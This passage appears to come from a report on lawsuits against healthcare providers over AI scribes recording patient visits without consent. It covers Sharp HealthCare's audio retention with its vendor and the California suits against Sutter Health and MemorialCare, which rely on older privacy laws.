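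The case also shows why patients may object to retention. According to *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*, a summary by the company Glacis, Sharp allegedly told Saucedo that the audio would stay on the vendor's servers for about 30 days and that Sharp couldn't delete it sooner. The recording he wanted removed was also the best evidence of what anyone had said during the visit.

Patients filed another suit over recording without consent, against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, in federal court on 8 April 2026, TechTarget reports. Paubox's *Sutter and Memorial Care face lawsuit over AI recording of patient visits* explains that the California suits rely on older privacy laws because the state's newer AI laws deal mainly with disclosure and deception. Neither suit addresses who is liable when a scribe's false entry leads to the wrong treatment.
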